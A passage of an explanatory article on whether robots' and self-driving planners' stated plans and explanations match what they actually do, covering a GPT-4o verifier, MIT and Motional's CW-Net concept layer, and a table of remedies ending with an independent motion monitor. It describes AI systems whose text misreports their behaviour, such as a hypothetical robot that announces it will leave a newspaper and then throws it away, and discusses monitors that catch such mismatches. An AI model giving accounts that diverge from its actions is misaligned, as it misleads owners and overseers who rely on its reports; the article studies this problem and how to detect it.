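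The verifier is also more likely to pass a wrong proposal the more proposals it checks. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, or what had happened to an object hidden behind another. If all ten proposals are wrong and the verifier passes one in 20 wrong proposals, there is a 40% chance that the robot executes a wrong movement that its software has recorded as checked. When no proposal passes, a robot could stop and tell its owner that it has not found a way to do the step, which would be more useful to her than a confident report.

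Checking ten proposals instead of one raised the average computing time per movement step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. The delays between subtasks are much longer than this average, because each question to GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds. A home robot that picked up and put down seven dishes would have 14 subtasks, so it would spend roughly two minutes waiting for answers even if the first proposal always passed.

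The test also gave SEAL perfect predictions, because the robot acted in the same simulator that predicted each outcome. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of the dining room, and either could wrongly predict that the glass would stay upright.

### Concepts that the planner has to use

Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, went further and rebuilt part of the decision process. They published their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in September 2026.

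A learned driving planner normally turns sensor data into a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret, then uses them to choose a path. CW-Net inserts a layer between these two stages. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained this layer on 130 million labelled scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The final stage has to use those concepts when it scores possible paths, and a display in the car shows the same concept values.

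*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test of CW-Net in a car with a safety driver. Tomov is a Motional engineer and one of the study's authors. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

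The display's explanation described the road wrongly but was correct about the planner, which the driver needed to understand. If a language model had written the explanation afterwards from the camera picture, it might well have given the cone as the cause, as the driver did.

The Czech site Centrum.cz describes another case, in which the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone. The display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver repositioned the car relative to the parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on. Using an explanation to change what the car does, as this driver did, is a good practical test of whether the explanation is faithful.

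In a third case, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept barely registered. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the researchers had not set up the experimental planner to use that information. The planner was choosing paths that led to a collision, and a separate backup system was braking. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist before anyone knew the full cause.

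The researchers also tested whether the display helps people predict what a car will do. One online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. Another, on situation awareness, analysed data from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. Predictions improved in both, including during surprising events in the larger study. MIT News calls the improvement significant but doesn't give its size. A person was driving the car in the larger study's road recordings, so the displayed concepts weren't controlling it. That study is therefore evidence that people can use the information, but the track tests are better evidence that it is faithful.

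CW-Net also depends on a list of concepts that somebody has to choose and label, and it recognised bicycles less reliably than other things. Because a concept's value is just a number, training could make it carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover. The team tested only a few situations with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners', which is encouraging, but the comparison is the developer's own.

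### If the robot works better anyway

A designer could argue that none of this matters if the reasoning makes the robot better at its job, and the evidence partly supports this. Duan and colleagues' asynchronous robot had less faithful text and a higher success rate than the original, and Alpamayo's driving improved in scenes where its explanations did not. Learning to write plans may teach a model something about objects and tasks that improves its movements, even if the plans later have little effect on them. On this view, writing the text helps train the robot, and nobody needs to read it.

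That is a reasonable argument for generating the text, but it doesn't justify showing it to an operator as an explanation. Suppose two robots each clear 90 of 100 tables correctly and throw away a newspaper on the other ten. In eight of those ten cases, the first robot announces beforehand that it will throw the newspaper away, while the second announces "I'll leave the newspaper" every time. Their success rates are identical, but only the first robot's text gives its owner a chance to save any newspapers. A high success rate may even make the second robot's text more dangerous, because its owner will have seen it come true 90 times and have little reason to keep checking.

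An owner who only wants to know what the robot will do next needs a reliable forecast, whatever produced it. If the text is "glass next" and the robot nearly always takes the glass, she can plan around it without caring whether the words caused the movement. But a forecast based on correlation is reliable only in situations similar to those in which somebody checked it, and people consult explanations most when something unusual happens.

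To know what would make the robot change course, its owner needs to know what causes its behavior. If she hears that the robot has stopped because of the door, she will open the door. If she can edit the written plan, she will expect the edit to change the movement. When the robot's explanation and plan have no influence on its movement, both actions are wasted, and she may conclude that the robot is broken or that she gave the wrong command.

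### Choosing between the remedies

Training, runtime checks and built-in concepts all require access to the robot's software. An independent monitor could instead track where the arm goes and compare that with the robot's report.

| Remedy | What it offers the operator | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for faithfulness | Text and movement agree more often | A trained critic and slightly less accurate paths | Text that agrees with the movement without causing it |
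| Runtime check | The robot tries to reject movements that wouldn't carry out the stated step | A reliable simulation, and several seconds per subtask | Wrong reasons, and the verifier's own mistakes |
| Built-in concepts | The displayed reasons feed into the decision | Labels for every concept, and changes inside the planner | Anything without a concept, and actions by other software |
| Independent motion monitor | A warning when the movement contradicts the report | Separate tracking of the arm and the objects | Reasons, later steps and conditions |

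Such a monitor could use the formula that Dragan and Srinivasa use to plan legible motion. Suppose the screen shows "glass" while the hand moves straight towards the plate. With the two objects 20 centimetres apart, as before, the monitor would give the plate a probability of 0.88 three quarters of the way there. With a warning threshold of 0.85, the robot could pause before it touched the plate. This would catch a robot that has acknowledged a new instruction but is still carrying out the old one. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false alarms, especially with a learned policy that doesn't take direct paths.

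The monitor has to be independent in practice. If it and the planner get objects' names from the same vision model, and that model has classed the vase as a dish, the report and the monitor will agree and both will be wrong. The monitor also has to report what it does. The backup brake in Motional's car was independent and prevented a collision, but to anyone watching, the stop looked like evidence that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. A home robot's safety layer should therefore identify the stops it makes as its own, so that the owner doesn't credit the planner with them.

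For a robot that clears tables, a motion monitor seems the best place to start, because it works with any policy and catches the mistakes an owner would most want to prevent, such as reaching for the vase. Built-in concepts work well for explaining why the robot stopped, because a short list of reasons, such as a person nearby, a shut door or a lost position, would cover most cases. A ten-second check is too slow to run for every plate, but it is worth running before the robot does something it can't undo, such as emptying a bowl into the bin.
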